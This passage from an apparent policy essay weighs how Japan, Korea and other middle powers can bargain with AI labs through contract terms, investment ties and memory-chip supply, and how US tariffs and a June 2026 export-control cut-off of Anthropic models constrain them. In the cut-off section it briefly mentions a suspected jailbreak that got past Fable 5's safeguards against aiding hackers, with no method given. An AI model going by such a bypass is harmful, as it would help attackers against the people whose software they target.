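In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions and API contracts too weak for something a whole economy depends on, because young companies set the terms and keep experimenting with prices and products. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the main developers that cover both the state's own use and the conditions on which private companies buy. OpenAI's existing deals with countries are a start, but in Leicht's view most are too narrow to supply a national economy.

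Leicht describes three dangers for a country that imports AI. The remedies in *Import Imperatives* rely mostly on having several suppliers, and the table adds some ordinary contract terms.

| Danger | What might happen | Terms that help | What they can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | The lab raises its rates or supplies a weaker model once the customer depends on it | A price ceiling, the right to leave with one's data, and software that works with several labs' models | All the labs raising prices together |
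| Rationed supply | The lab moves computing power to training or to customers at home | Reserved capacity, with damages for diverting it, and contracts with providers in several places | A general shortage |
| A complete cut-off | The lab stops the service | A period to wind down, a refund and help with moving; for secret work, a model in a secure domestic data centre | An order from the lab's home government |

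Forethought, a research group, proposes that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. A ministry's contract with an AI lab could entitle the ministry to the lowest price and earliest release date that the lab gives any comparable customer. An auditor would have to check that the lab complies, since the ministry can't see other customers' contracts.

Rationing is harder to deal with because nobody can stockpile AI, as Leicht points out, and a supplier can always blame circumstances. The size of the damages therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for reserved capacity and a shortage lets the lab sell that capacity to someone else for $25 million. The lab gains by breaking the contract unless the damages exceed

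*$25 million − $10 million = $15 million.*

Labs' standard terms generally cap their liability at about a year's fees. With a cap of $10 million, the lab would still have a net gain of $5 million. A buyer that cares about continuity should negotiate a higher cap before it asks for a discount.

Leicht regards a complete cut-off as a last resort because it would ruin the exporting country's reputation and badly damage the companies' business. No contract rules out a cut-off. Most commercial contracts excuse a supplier that stops because its own government ordered it to, and no lab would sign one that didn't. The buyer can still ask for its data and prepaid money back and, if the government's order allows, for a few weeks to switch to a fallback.

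### SoftBank and OpenAI

Japan has a much closer connection to an AI lab than government procurement could create. The Japanese investment company SoftBank Group has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral*. At the end of September, before investing the last $10 billion, SoftBank valued its holding at $99.6 billion, about $45 billion more than it had paid by then.

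SoftBank couldn't deliver a safety concession to Tokyo by voting its OpenAI shares, because its stake doesn't give it control. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns a special class of stock that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation also has sole authority over safety and security decisions.

An investor usually has most influence before it pays. SoftBank has now paid the last instalment, using borrowed money. News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue* describes the bond sale as the largest of its kind in the company's history. SoftBank has also taken out a $10 billion loan tied to the value of its OpenAI shares. Singh explains that the shares aren't formally pledged, but a big fall in their value could force SoftBank to put up more cash or repay early. Threatening to sell its stake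 would therefore put SoftBank's own finances at risk.

A SoftBank company also expects to build and run an eight-gigawatt data centre complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. This gives SoftBank some leverage while OpenAI is short of computing power, since a site that size would take years to replace. But SoftBank would have few other possible tenants for the complex. Its results already vary widely with such investments. Gains on OpenAI produced a quarterly profit of 1.83 trillion yen in the spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026). For the following six months SoftBank reported a loss of 768 billion yen, which News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers* attributes largely to a review of its American data centre plans. Each company could hurt the other, but SoftBank would have more trouble replacing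 OpenAI than OpenAI would have finding another investor.

#### The Japanese joint venture

The two companies launched SB OAI Japan in November 2025. OpenAI owns half, and SoftBank Group and its telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., share the other half through a holding company, according to SoftBank (2025). The venture's main product, Crystal intelligence, combines OpenAI's business software with engineers who fit it to a customer's systems. It is for sale only in Japan, mainly to large companies, and SoftBank Corp. is the first user.

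The project has moved more slowly than its first announcement suggested. According to Hedder's *SoftBank and OpenAI Launch AI Joint Venture in Japan*, SoftBank planned to pay OpenAI $3 billion a year. That would have equalled 23% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, many times what any of the three governments could plausibly spend. But in February 2026 SoftBank was still testing OpenAI's new platform for AI agents internally. In *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), SoftBank promised customers a rollout of Crystal intelligence within 2026.

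A security product reached the market faster. In June, Son announced a service that uses OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses in companies' software. It is for the 3,000 leading companies behind Japan's airports, power systems and other infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026). By August, SoftBank Corp. had 1,000 people installing it, SoftBank (2026) reports. SoftBank offered launch attendees a free diagnosis but did not announce a price.

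#### Can the Japanese state use SoftBank's influence?

The government has some leverage over SoftBank. In June the economy ministry chose Noetra, which SoftBank leads, to receive up to 1 trillion yen of public money over five years. The first 387.3 billion yen comes this fiscal year, and the rest depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). But that condition concerns Noetra's model, so if the ministry withheld the money to make SoftBank press OpenAI for incident reports, it would delay its own project. The full 1 trillion yen is also less than a tenth of what SoftBank has invested in OpenAI.

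A dispute over the messaging app LINE shows what informal pressure can do. After a data leak, the communications ministry told LINE's operator in 2024 to review its ties with the Korean internet company Naver, which controlled the operator jointly with SoftBank. The ministry also asked SoftBank to help. SoftBank opened talks about buying some of Naver's stake, but by July it had said a deal was unlikely in the short term. SoftBank was willing to negotiate when the request would have increased its own control, and it is unlikely to try harder when a request would cost its largest investment money.

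The joint venture is more useful to the Japanese government than the shareholding. It has a Tokyo address and sells only in Japan, so a regulator can serve it with orders and interrupt its business. Japan's economic security law requires designated infrastructure operators to submit plans to the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance. Where the patching service falls under that law, ministries could ask for deletion of customers' vulnerability data, notice of model changes and prompt incident reports. They wouldn't need SoftBank's goodwill, because the airport or power company needs the approval.

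### Samsung, SK and OpenAI

Korean companies, by contrast, supply OpenAI. In October 2025 Sam Altman met President Lee Jae-myung and the heads of Samsung and SK in Seoul and announced agreements under Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme.

| Subject | Form | How firm it was when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, up to 900,000 wafers a month | Letters of intent with Samsung and SK | A production target, with no published price or duty to buy |
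| A data centre with SK Telecom | Memorandum | A plan to work together |
| Data centres outside the Seoul region | Memorandum with the science ministry | An agreement to study the idea |
| Sales of ChatGPT to Korean companies | Reseller agreement with Samsung SDS, an IT company | A commercial contract, with unpublished terms |

SK said the 900,000 figure was more than twice the whole industry's capacity for high-bandwidth memory at the time. OpenAI describes "plans" to scale up production and partnerships that "aim" to expand data centres. That wording leaves OpenAI free to buy less if its needs change, even if a supplier has already built a factory to meet them. Before building, Samsung or SK should want a take-or-pay contract, under which OpenAI pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't collect the chips.

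The Korean data centres were tiny compared with the American ones. Officials mentioned an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, one four-hundredth of that planned for the Ohio complex. OpenAI could have abandoned them with little loss, and the ministry had no way to object under its memorandum.

Samsung has more leverage over OpenAI than the ministry does because it supplies the company, resells its products and has since bought ChatGPT for its staff worldwide. But Samsung will use that leverage to get better prices and larger orders. If the government wants incident reports from OpenAI, it has to ask for them itself or give Samsung a reason to do so.

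### When a supply position gives leverage

A supplier's country has leverage when the buyer has few other sources, developing a new one would take a long time, and the country's government can stop the sale. High-bandwidth memory easily meets the first two conditions because only SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large quantities, and a new factory takes years to build.

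The weak point in Korea's leverage is its government's limited control over the memory supply. Private companies own the factories, and the United States already restricts where they can send these chips. A US rule of December 2024 limits sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, even by Korean companies, because they use American technology to make it. Most of the memory goes to Nvidia and other chip designers, whose processors serve every lab, so Korea can't withhold it from one lab without disrupting deliveries to the others. The disruption would also affect Korea's own frontier project, which needs 10,000 Nvidia processors.

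Using the position would also be very expensive. Suppose Korean companies sell $30 billion of AI memory a year and keep half of that as profit. Stopping sales for three months would cost them

*$30 billion × 0.5 ÷ 4 = $3.75 billion.*

If the lab's concession is worth $60 million a year to Korea, as in the earlier example of a credible threat, Korea would need more than 60 years to recover the loss. Customers would probably make up some of the missed orders later, which would reduce the loss, but they would also start looking for more reliable suppliers.

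Japan tried this in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. The two countries were in a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, but Tokyo denied that the controls were connected to it. Japan dominated the supply of all three chemicals, yet Korean factories kept running. The Korean government paid for domestic substitutes, Japanese producers lost sales, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. China did better in 2025, when its export controls on rare earths helped to win a suspension of some new American export restrictions. China met all the conditions because it refines most of the world's supply and its government can refuse export licences.

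Chatham House thinks energy could give middle powers more leverage than any other AI input, because it may be the main bottleneck by 2030. That would help Canada or the Gulf states, but Japan, Korea and Singapore import most of their fuel. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj discusses a proposal to combine Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment and Dutch lithography in one negotiating position, on the grounds that each is fragile by itself.

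Korea would lose much less by offering supply than by withholding it. When memory chips are scarce, a lab would value priority access to them. The government could help the memory makers expand on condition that the lab reserves computing power for Korean customers. If both sides deliver in instalments, neither has to trust the other for long.

### Leverage or capture

Leicht has since recommended closer ties than a supply contract, advising countries in an 80,000 Hours interview to integrate particular parts of their industry with American AI development. The essay "Alliance Engine" develops this case, arguing that allies with factories have the data and expertise labs need for industrial AI, so they can win a share of the growth and gain leverage over American companies. Neither side could safely exploit the arrangement, it argues, because each would depend on the other.

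Competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that this would give the labs control of European industry. In her view, bargaining power depends on what each side can do if the deal fails, and a factory can't easily leave once it has built its work around one lab's model and runs it on an affiliated cloud. The model would also take in the company's designs, prices, margins and correspondence. Caffarra doubts that a contract could preserve the terms, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable". The same thing happened in Europe with search engines and app stores, which attracted businesses with fair terms and later used their position to favour their own services.

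The joint venture in Tokyo gives Caffarra's argument some support. SoftBank and OpenAI each own half of it, but OpenAI also supplies the model. Suppose the venture sells $100 million of services, spends $40 million on staff and pays OpenAI $40 million for the model. The owners split the remaining $20 million, so SoftBank gets $10 million. If OpenAI raises its fee to $55 million, the profit falls to $5 million and SoftBank gets $2.5 million. OpenAI's total rises from $50 million to $57.5 million, before its own costs. Equal ownership protects SoftBank only if the contract also limits the fee, and the companies haven't published any such limit.

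The memory agreements fit Leicht's account better. Samsung and SK can sell to Nvidia, Google or other buyers, and supplying OpenAI doesn't require them to disclose how they run their factories. But their leverage comes from staying independent of OpenAI, which is Caffarra's point about alternatives. Deeper integration might reduce that leverage.

Caffarra goes too far on contracts. Courts and arbitrators routinely enforce promises to pay a sum, delete a file or give notice by a certain date. They are much less able to enforce a promise that next year's model will match the one an American rival gets, because the parties can't describe that model yet. A framework agreement like the one Leicht wants would contain both kinds of promise, and a government should give the second kind much less weight. The same caution applies to what Chatham House calls alignment, in which a country commits to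 one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access.

An official can estimate how much a company depends on its current lab from the cost of switching to another. If switching would cost a carmaker $5 million, its current lab can raise its charges by nearly $5 million in total before the carmaker would save money by leaving. Software that works with several models lowers the switching cost, as does running part of the work on a second lab's model each year.

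By this test, SoftBank's patching service locks customers in less than it appears to. A power company could use another lab's model to check the same software next year, and it would keep the repairs already made. The lasting risk is the record of weaknesses in 3,000 companies' systems, which a change of supplier wouldn't erase. The Japanese government should decide who may keep that record, and where, before more of those companies sign up.

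## Preparing for tariffs and cut-offs by the lab's home government

A lab that objects to another country's rule can complain to its own government. The US government can put tariffs on that country's exports and forbid American labs to serve foreigners. It used both powers in 2026, though apparently never to punish a country for regulating AI.

A dispute with a company can become a dispute with its government within a day. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He also threatened high tariffs, which the trade specialist Yan Guangpu expects to hit European exporters that have little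 to do with technology (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026).

Trump's legal tool was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign policies that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce, including services and investment. If USTR finds against a country, it can put tariffs on almost any of that country's goods. A Korean washing machine maker could therefore lose its American customers because of a Korean order about a chatbot.

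### Korea's promises and the American complaints

In late 2025 Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington agreed to cut its tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) also commits both governments to ensuring that American companies face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services. The clause mentions online platform rules and network usage fees, which internet providers want to charge companies such as Netflix for carrying their traffic. Both governments also promise to make it easier to send location, reinsurance and personal data abroad. USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade* adds a Korean promise to make competition cases fairer, including by recognising attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's communications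 with its lawyers confidential.

The digital clause doesn't mention AI, but a chatbot sold over the internet is plausibly a digital service. An American lab could argue that an AI rule is an unnecessary barrier, and the clause doesn't define "unnecessary" or provide a tribunal to interpret it. *Korea's Regulatory Discrimination Against US Tech Firms Demands a Solution* (Nagrath, 2026) proposes a dedicated mechanism for settling digital disputes between the two countries. Until they have one, the US government can decide for itself whether Korea has complied.

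So far American complaints have mostly concerned other subjects.

| American complaint | Subject | What Korea had done by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A bill to restrain dominant online platforms | Competition | Stopped advancing it |
| A bill on platforms' dealings with the businesses that use them | Competition | Left it pending |
| A telecoms bill and network usage fees | Telecoms | Passed no law requiring the fees |
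| A bill to limit delivery apps' commissions | Platforms | Left it pending |
| Limits on exporting detailed map data | Data | Taken steps to allow exports |
| A duty on platforms to remove false information | Online speech | Brought it into force |
| A fine on the online retailer Coupang | Privacy | Imposed the fine and continued a separate competition investigation |
| Support for makers of chips, cars and petrochemicals | Industrial policy | Kept it |
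| A tender for AI chips open only to Korean companies | AI procurement | Defended it |

CCIA, a trade association of American technology companies, addressed the three bills still pending in its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*, dated 2 November 2026. 정 (2026), in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까*, names the bills and cites a Politico report that USTR was considering a Section 301 investigation of digital rules in Korea, the EU and Australia. Eighteen Republican members of Congress had also written to USTR, claiming that Korea's digital rules could cost the American economy up to $525 billion over ten years. That averages $52.5 billion a year, more than half of all US sales to Korea in 2025, so the estimate is hard to believe.

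The angriest dispute is over Coupang, which has its headquarters in the United States but most of its customers in Korea. Korea's privacy regulator fined it about $410 million after a leak of about 33 million users' data. *韓 쿠팡 과징금, 국가 간 약속 어긴 행위* (서, 2026) relays a Fox News report in which a White House official said the fine broke a promise between the two countries. In 2025, the regulator had fined SK Telecom, a Korean company, 134.8 billion won (roughly $97 million) for a leak affecting about 23 million people. Coupang's fine was about three times as large per person affected, but the maximum fine depends on revenue, and Coupang's revenue is much higher.

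Retaliation can also target officials personally. *US bill targets foreign officials over alleged discrimination against American firms* (Nam, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that could bar foreign officials accused of such discrimination from entering the United States, with the Coupang case as its main example. USTR has been slower to act. It received a petition about Coupang in January 2026 but had not opened an investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*.

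The only complaint in the table about AI concerns who may sell to the government. In its 2026 report on trade barriers, USTR objected that in May 2025 the Korean science ministry had let only Korean companies bid to supply GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). An official told the newspaper that special circumstances justified the restriction. Korea's much larger frontier AI project could provoke the same objection if the ministry again excludes American cloud companies. A country that builds a fallback to depend less on American labs may give Washington another reason to complain.

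### Which rules Korea changed under pressure

The evidence of American influence is strongest for the platform bills. The Washington Examiner's *US tech firms face growing scrutiny in South Korea* reports that work on the bill to restrain dominant platforms halted after the Trump administration and Congress objected. ITIF's *South Korea’s Single-Firm Conduct Regulation* (2025) also says that Korea paused the bill because of American concerns, but accuses Korea of a "bait and switch" for proceeding with a second platform bill. Two days after the two governments published the fact sheet, Park (2025), a reporter for *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, wrote that the Korean government was likely to put its platform legislation on hold. A year later American companies were still lobbying against the second bill, so the pressure had delayed it but not stopped it.

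Korea has also done some of what it promised. In a statement marking the fact sheet's anniversary, CCIA (2026) praised Korea for enabling exports of detailed maps and introducing attorney-client privilege. The fact sheet covers both subjects, so the deal probably explains at least the timing. The Korea Times (2026) reports that a presidential official told reporters in April that Korea stood by its pledge on network fees and had passed no law to enforce such fees. Korea had no such law before the pledge either, so the lack of one now is weak evidence of pressure.

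But Korea held out over a revised law that makes platforms remove false information. The law took effect on 7 July despite repeated objections from the State Department (박, 2026, *'쿠팡 두둔' 美 공화당 의원들, 韓 정부에 개정 '정통망법' 항의 서한*). When Republican lawmakers protested in August, the Korean foreign ministry replied that the law protected users (Bahk, 2026, *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*). In September the head of Korea's Fair Trade Commission said it would keep enforcing the law regardless of a company's nationality. Lee (2026), in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*, reports that the commission's investigation of Coupang was by then complicating the talks on the promised investment.

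It is harder to tell whether American pressure affected the AI Basic Act. The science ministry was softening the terms of the grace period when the two governments published the fact sheet, which is consistent with such pressure. But opinion within Korea was also shifting towards lighter rules, and no public evidence links the ministry's decision to Washington. ITIF had criticised the Act's thresholds for foreign companies in 2025, but the ministry kept them. Neither the industry's letter nor the case for the November tariffs concerns the Act.

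### ITIF's comparison of fines

*South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, a report for ITIF by Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), makes the main statistical case that Korea discriminates against American companies. It found that the Fair Trade Commission's average fine on an American company from 2016 through 2025 was 21 times its average fine on a Korean one. Cases about abuse of a dominant market position accounted for 87% of the American total. Without those cases, the ratio falls to three.

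A few very large fines can produce such a ratio without any bias. At the end of 2016 the commission fined the American chip designer Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won over its patent licences. Among 50 fines, that one alone would raise the average by more than 20 billion won. Korean competition fines also depend on the sales that the offence affected. The American companies in the data are probably mostly very large, while the Korean ones presumably include many small firms.

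A comparison with sales is fairer and gives a much smaller gap. Nicastro and colleagues found that foreign companies' share of the fines was eight percentage points above their share of corporate sales in Korea, while large Korean business groups' share was eight points below theirs. Those gaps could reflect bias, but they could also arise if foreign companies more often dominate their markets or commit more serious offences. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar offences by companies of similar size. ITIF (2026) itself acknowledged in January that Korea had vigorously enforced its competition law against many Korean and other non-American companies.

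An AI regulator should expect the same argument, because almost all the frontier labs selling in Korea are American. If the science ministry starts fining labs in 2027, most of the fines could easily fall on American companies even if the ministry treats every lab alike.

### The tariff proposal of November 2026

The US government needed a new legal basis for its tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" ones in February 2026. In July it announced a 12.5% tariff on Korean goods on the grounds that Korea does too little against forced labour. On 25 November the US Trade Representative decided that Korea and 13 other economies, including Japan and the EU, also had policies that create too much manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

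USTR cited cheap loans from Korea's state-owned banks and a planned chip cluster in the south-west. According to 정 (2026), in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*, it also cited the fact that two Korean companies make more than 70% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of working memory in computers. Korea's strength in memory, which gives it some leverage over the labs, thus became part of the case for taxing its exports.

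The proposed increase would add at most 2.5 percentage points to the forced-labour tariff, which keeps the total within the agreed 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). But *Korea stands by industrial policy after US tariff proposal* (Jie, 2026) reports that USTR also outlined a rate of up to 25%, which it could use if it finds the consultations or Korea's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Those commitments presumably include the digital clause. If so, a dispute over a platform bill or an AI rule could raise a tariff whose legal basis is excess manufacturing capacity.

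An official can estimate how much this risk should weigh against a demand:

*expected cost = added chance of the higher tariff × cost of the higher tariff*

The United States imported more than $125 billion of goods from Korea in 2025, but the proposal exempts cars, chips and steel, which face separate tariffs. Suppose that it covers $50 billion of the goods, that the rate rises by ten percentage points, and that Korean exporters bear half of the increase. The cost to Korea is then

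*$50 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 = $2.5 billion a year.*

In the earlier example of a credible threat, the lab's concession was worth $60 million a year to the state. At that value, the demand is worth making only if it raises the chance of the higher tariff by less than 2.4 percentage points. A request for an incident report that the labs have already endorsed probably meets this condition, but a fine of several hundred million dollars on an American company probably doesn't, unless it secures something far more valuable.

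Korea has decided not to make major changes to its industrial policy in response, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). Its industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said that keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result". He has reason to be calm because USTR offered Japan and the EU the same ceiling, so Korean exporters would fall behind those competitors only if Korea alone moved to 25%.

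### Digital clauses in Japan's and Malaysia's agreements

Japan has had a digital trade agreement with the United States since 2020. Under Article 17, neither government may demand a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling software in its territory. A regulator may still demand either for a specific investigation or inspection. Negotiators wrote this before large language models were a commercial product, so lawyers could argue about whether a model's weights count as an algorithm expressed in source code. A Japanese ministry could avoid that argument by testing a model through its interface, which requires neither the code nor the weights.

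Malaysia accepted broader terms in its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. It promised not to impose discriminatory taxes on digital services or make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund. It also agreed not to require American companies to give access to their technology or source code as a condition of doing business. A general duty to submit models for testing before release might break that promise, depending on how much access the testers need. The US Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that Malaysia was bargaining over, so the agreement's future is uncertain. Its text still shows what American negotiators want.

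Korea's clause is vaguer than Japan's or Malaysia's. It leaves the ministry free to ask for source code, but it also lets the US government object to almost any rule as unnecessary. An official drafting an AI law would find Japan's clause easier to work with, because it sets out what a regulator can still demand.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Control over access worked differently, and no deployer state provoked it. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. It gave selected companies access first, and had only just announced that it was extending access to fifteen partner countries when the cut-off came. The EU got access in early June only after weeks of talks, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). Governments that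 Anthropic left out had to look for flaws in their hospitals' and banks' software with weaker tools.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, to the general public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality and switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

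Because the order applied to people rather than places, running the models in a Korean data centre would not have exempted Korean users. The order was also hard for an outsider to predict. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping hackers. The company thought the weakness was narrow and gave hackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models, but it obeyed the order the same day.

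Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few customers depended on it. A similar order against a model that companies had used for six months would do much more damage.

Customers couldn't simply switch to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited it to vetted partners and delayed its public launch. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's complaint that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". A country that had contracts with both labs could still use their older models, but having a second American supplier didn't protect its access to the newest ones.

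The government restored access first to Americans, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

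Nothing in those terms suggests that a deployer state influenced the outcome. Anthropic made all three promises to the US government, and none gives a foreign customer any right to notice or continued service. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission was "assessing" Anthropic's statement, and the EU cited the shutdown as further evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Korea and Japan don't appear in Sobhan's account of the reversal, though either may have lobbied in private. Anthropic opened its Seoul office that month, and 이's report on the opening included an assurance that the export controls would soon be resolved. Korea and Japan have since put more money into their own models, but their programmes began before the cut-off.

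The episode also suggests that a home government may not always take its lab's side. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude when it issued the order. The administration might do little to help Anthropic in a dispute with a Korean ministry, but still retaliate against a rule that also affected Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Precautions

The first precaution is to write rules that treat domestic and foreign companies alike. A duty to report incidents should apply to LG and Upstage as well as OpenAI, with the same form and deadline. If a duty applies only to foreign companies, as the duty to appoint a representative does, the ministry should explain why. The reason for that duty is that Korean companies already have an address in Korea. The ministry should also publish each fine as a share of the sales that the offence affected, so that nobody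 has to rely on crude averages.

Even a rule that treats all labs equally may fall mainly on American ones, because they make the best models. Equal treatment also doesn't rule out Section 301 action, because USTR can act against a policy it considers unreasonable even if the policy doesn't discriminate. Equal treatment wouldn't have affected November's tariff proposal, which concerns factories.

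Demands are also safer when they match something the lab has already promised, such as the safety documents it writes for California or the EU. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the US government, and a deployer state could ask for the same notice when the activity affects its citizens. A company can't easily call a request an unnecessary barrier when it already does the same thing at home. But this approach gets a state only what others have already obtained, and the US government might forbid a lab to share sensitive security findings with foreigners.

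Ministers can lower the risk further by explaining a rule in Washington before they enforce it. In July Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met USTR, ten members of Congress and representatives of companies including Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. He told the companies that Korea's digital policies didn't single out any country (박, 2026, *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*). Four months later USTR still proposed the tariffs, but kept them within the agreed ceiling. Such talks may have helped, though the $350 billion pledge is a more likely reason.

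USTR's hearing on the tariffs is due to start on 25 January 2027, and the Fair Trade Commission's deadline for representatives and the possible end of the AI Basic Act's grace period both fall in the week before. Korea needn't postpone its rules for the hearing, because doing so would encourage American companies to ask for more tariff threats. Korea would be wise to begin by sending written reminders to every company, Korean or foreign, that has missed a deadline, and to save any large fine for a case with an obvious victim.

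Preparing for a loss of service is mostly administrative work. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every system that calls a frontier model, including those that reach it through another supplier's software. Some programs switch to the newest model automatically, so a ministry may be using one without having chosen it. For each important task, officials should select a substitute, check that it meets the rules on data and security, and practise switching to it. A tax office that needed ten days to approve a substitute would have been without service for more than half of the 18 days between the order and its reversal, whereas with advance approval it might have lost only an afternoon.

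The substitutes should include one that doesn't depend on an American company's continuing service, given what happened to GPT-5.6. Even a well-rehearsed plan won't deter a cut-off order, and it can't replace a model that is much better than any other at finding software flaws. During a cut-off, a hospital could keep handling its letters and records with an older model while attackers who still had access to a stronger one searched its systems for weaknesses.

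## Competing for investment or acting with other states

Labs and cloud companies choose where in Asia to put their offices, research teams and data centres, and most governments in the region want them. Suppose Korea fears that a strict AI law will send this investment to Japan, so it lightens the law. Japan has the same fear about Korea and lightens its own. Their rules still match, so neither attracts more investment than before, and both have weaker rules than they wanted. Economists call this a race to the bottom. How seriously a government should take this risk depends on how much investment would move in response to stricter rules.

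### A two-state example

Two states compete for investment worth 10 in total. If their rules match, each gets 5. Strict rules are worth 3 to the state that has them, for instance because they prevent accidents. If both states have strict rules, each therefore gets 8, compared with 5 if both have light rules.

| A state's own rules | Its neighbour's rules | Its total if all investment goes to the lighter state | Its total if only one unit moves |
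|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 8 | 8 |
| Light | Strict | 10 | 6 |
| Strict | Light | 3 | 7 |
| Light | Light | 5 | 5 |

If all the investment goes to the state with lighter rules, each state does better with light rules whatever its neighbour does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the neighbour is strict, and 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour is light. Both states therefore choose light rules and get 5, although they would each get 8 if both were strict. If only one unit of investment moves, each state does better with strict rules. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the neighbour is strict, and 7 instead of 5 if the neighbour is light, so there is no race to loosen rules.

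The break-even point is easy to find. Let *m* be the investment that leaves a strict state when its neighbour has lighter rules. Against a strict neighbour, a state gets 5 + *m* with light rules and 8 with strict ones. Against a light neighbour, it gets 5 with light rules and 8 − *m* with strict ones. In both cases light rules pay only if

*m > 3.*

The investment that moves must be worth more than the rules are. Here that means 60% of the strict state's share.

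The example assumes that lighter rules only move investment between states. If they also brought new investment into the region, the total would have to grow from 10 to 16 for two states with light rules to do as well as two with strict rules.

Governments have to act on guesses about *m*, and the companies they ask have a reason to exaggerate it. If each government believes that four units would move when only one would, both lighten their rules and lose 3 for nothing.

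### How far investment follows AI rules

Moving an office from Seoul to Tokyo would not free a lab from Korea's AI Basic Act, which covers services for Korean users wherever the lab keeps its staff and servers. Most of what a deployer state can ask of a lab likewise applies wherever the lab is based. Rules on the investment itself, such as limits on building data centres, give a lab a stronger reason to go elsewhere. A lab might also avoid a country because a local office gives the regulator premises to inspect and a bank account to seize, but this hasn't kept the leading labs out of Asia.

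Anthropic opened an office in Seoul four months before Singapore, although Korea has a binding AI statute and Singapore has none. AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026) lists the company's earlier offices in the region as Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney. The Seoul office opened almost five months after Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. OpenAI set up its Korean company in 2025, a few months after parliament passed the Act. *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted closer ties with Korean technology companies, start-ups and research institutions. For Singapore, Ang reports that Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's international managing director, pointed to one of the world's highest rates of Claude use per person.

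Few companies would say publicly that they chose a country for its lax rules, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. The cities they choose are better evidence, but mostly about sales offices, which have to be near customers. Research teams can move more easily. *OpenAI to open Singapore AI lab as Apac investments ramp up* (Cheng, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans an AI lab in Singapore and will commit more than $234 million in support of the national AI strategy. Singapore's voluntary rules may have helped, but so may its engineers, its airport and its government's eagerness to be a partner.

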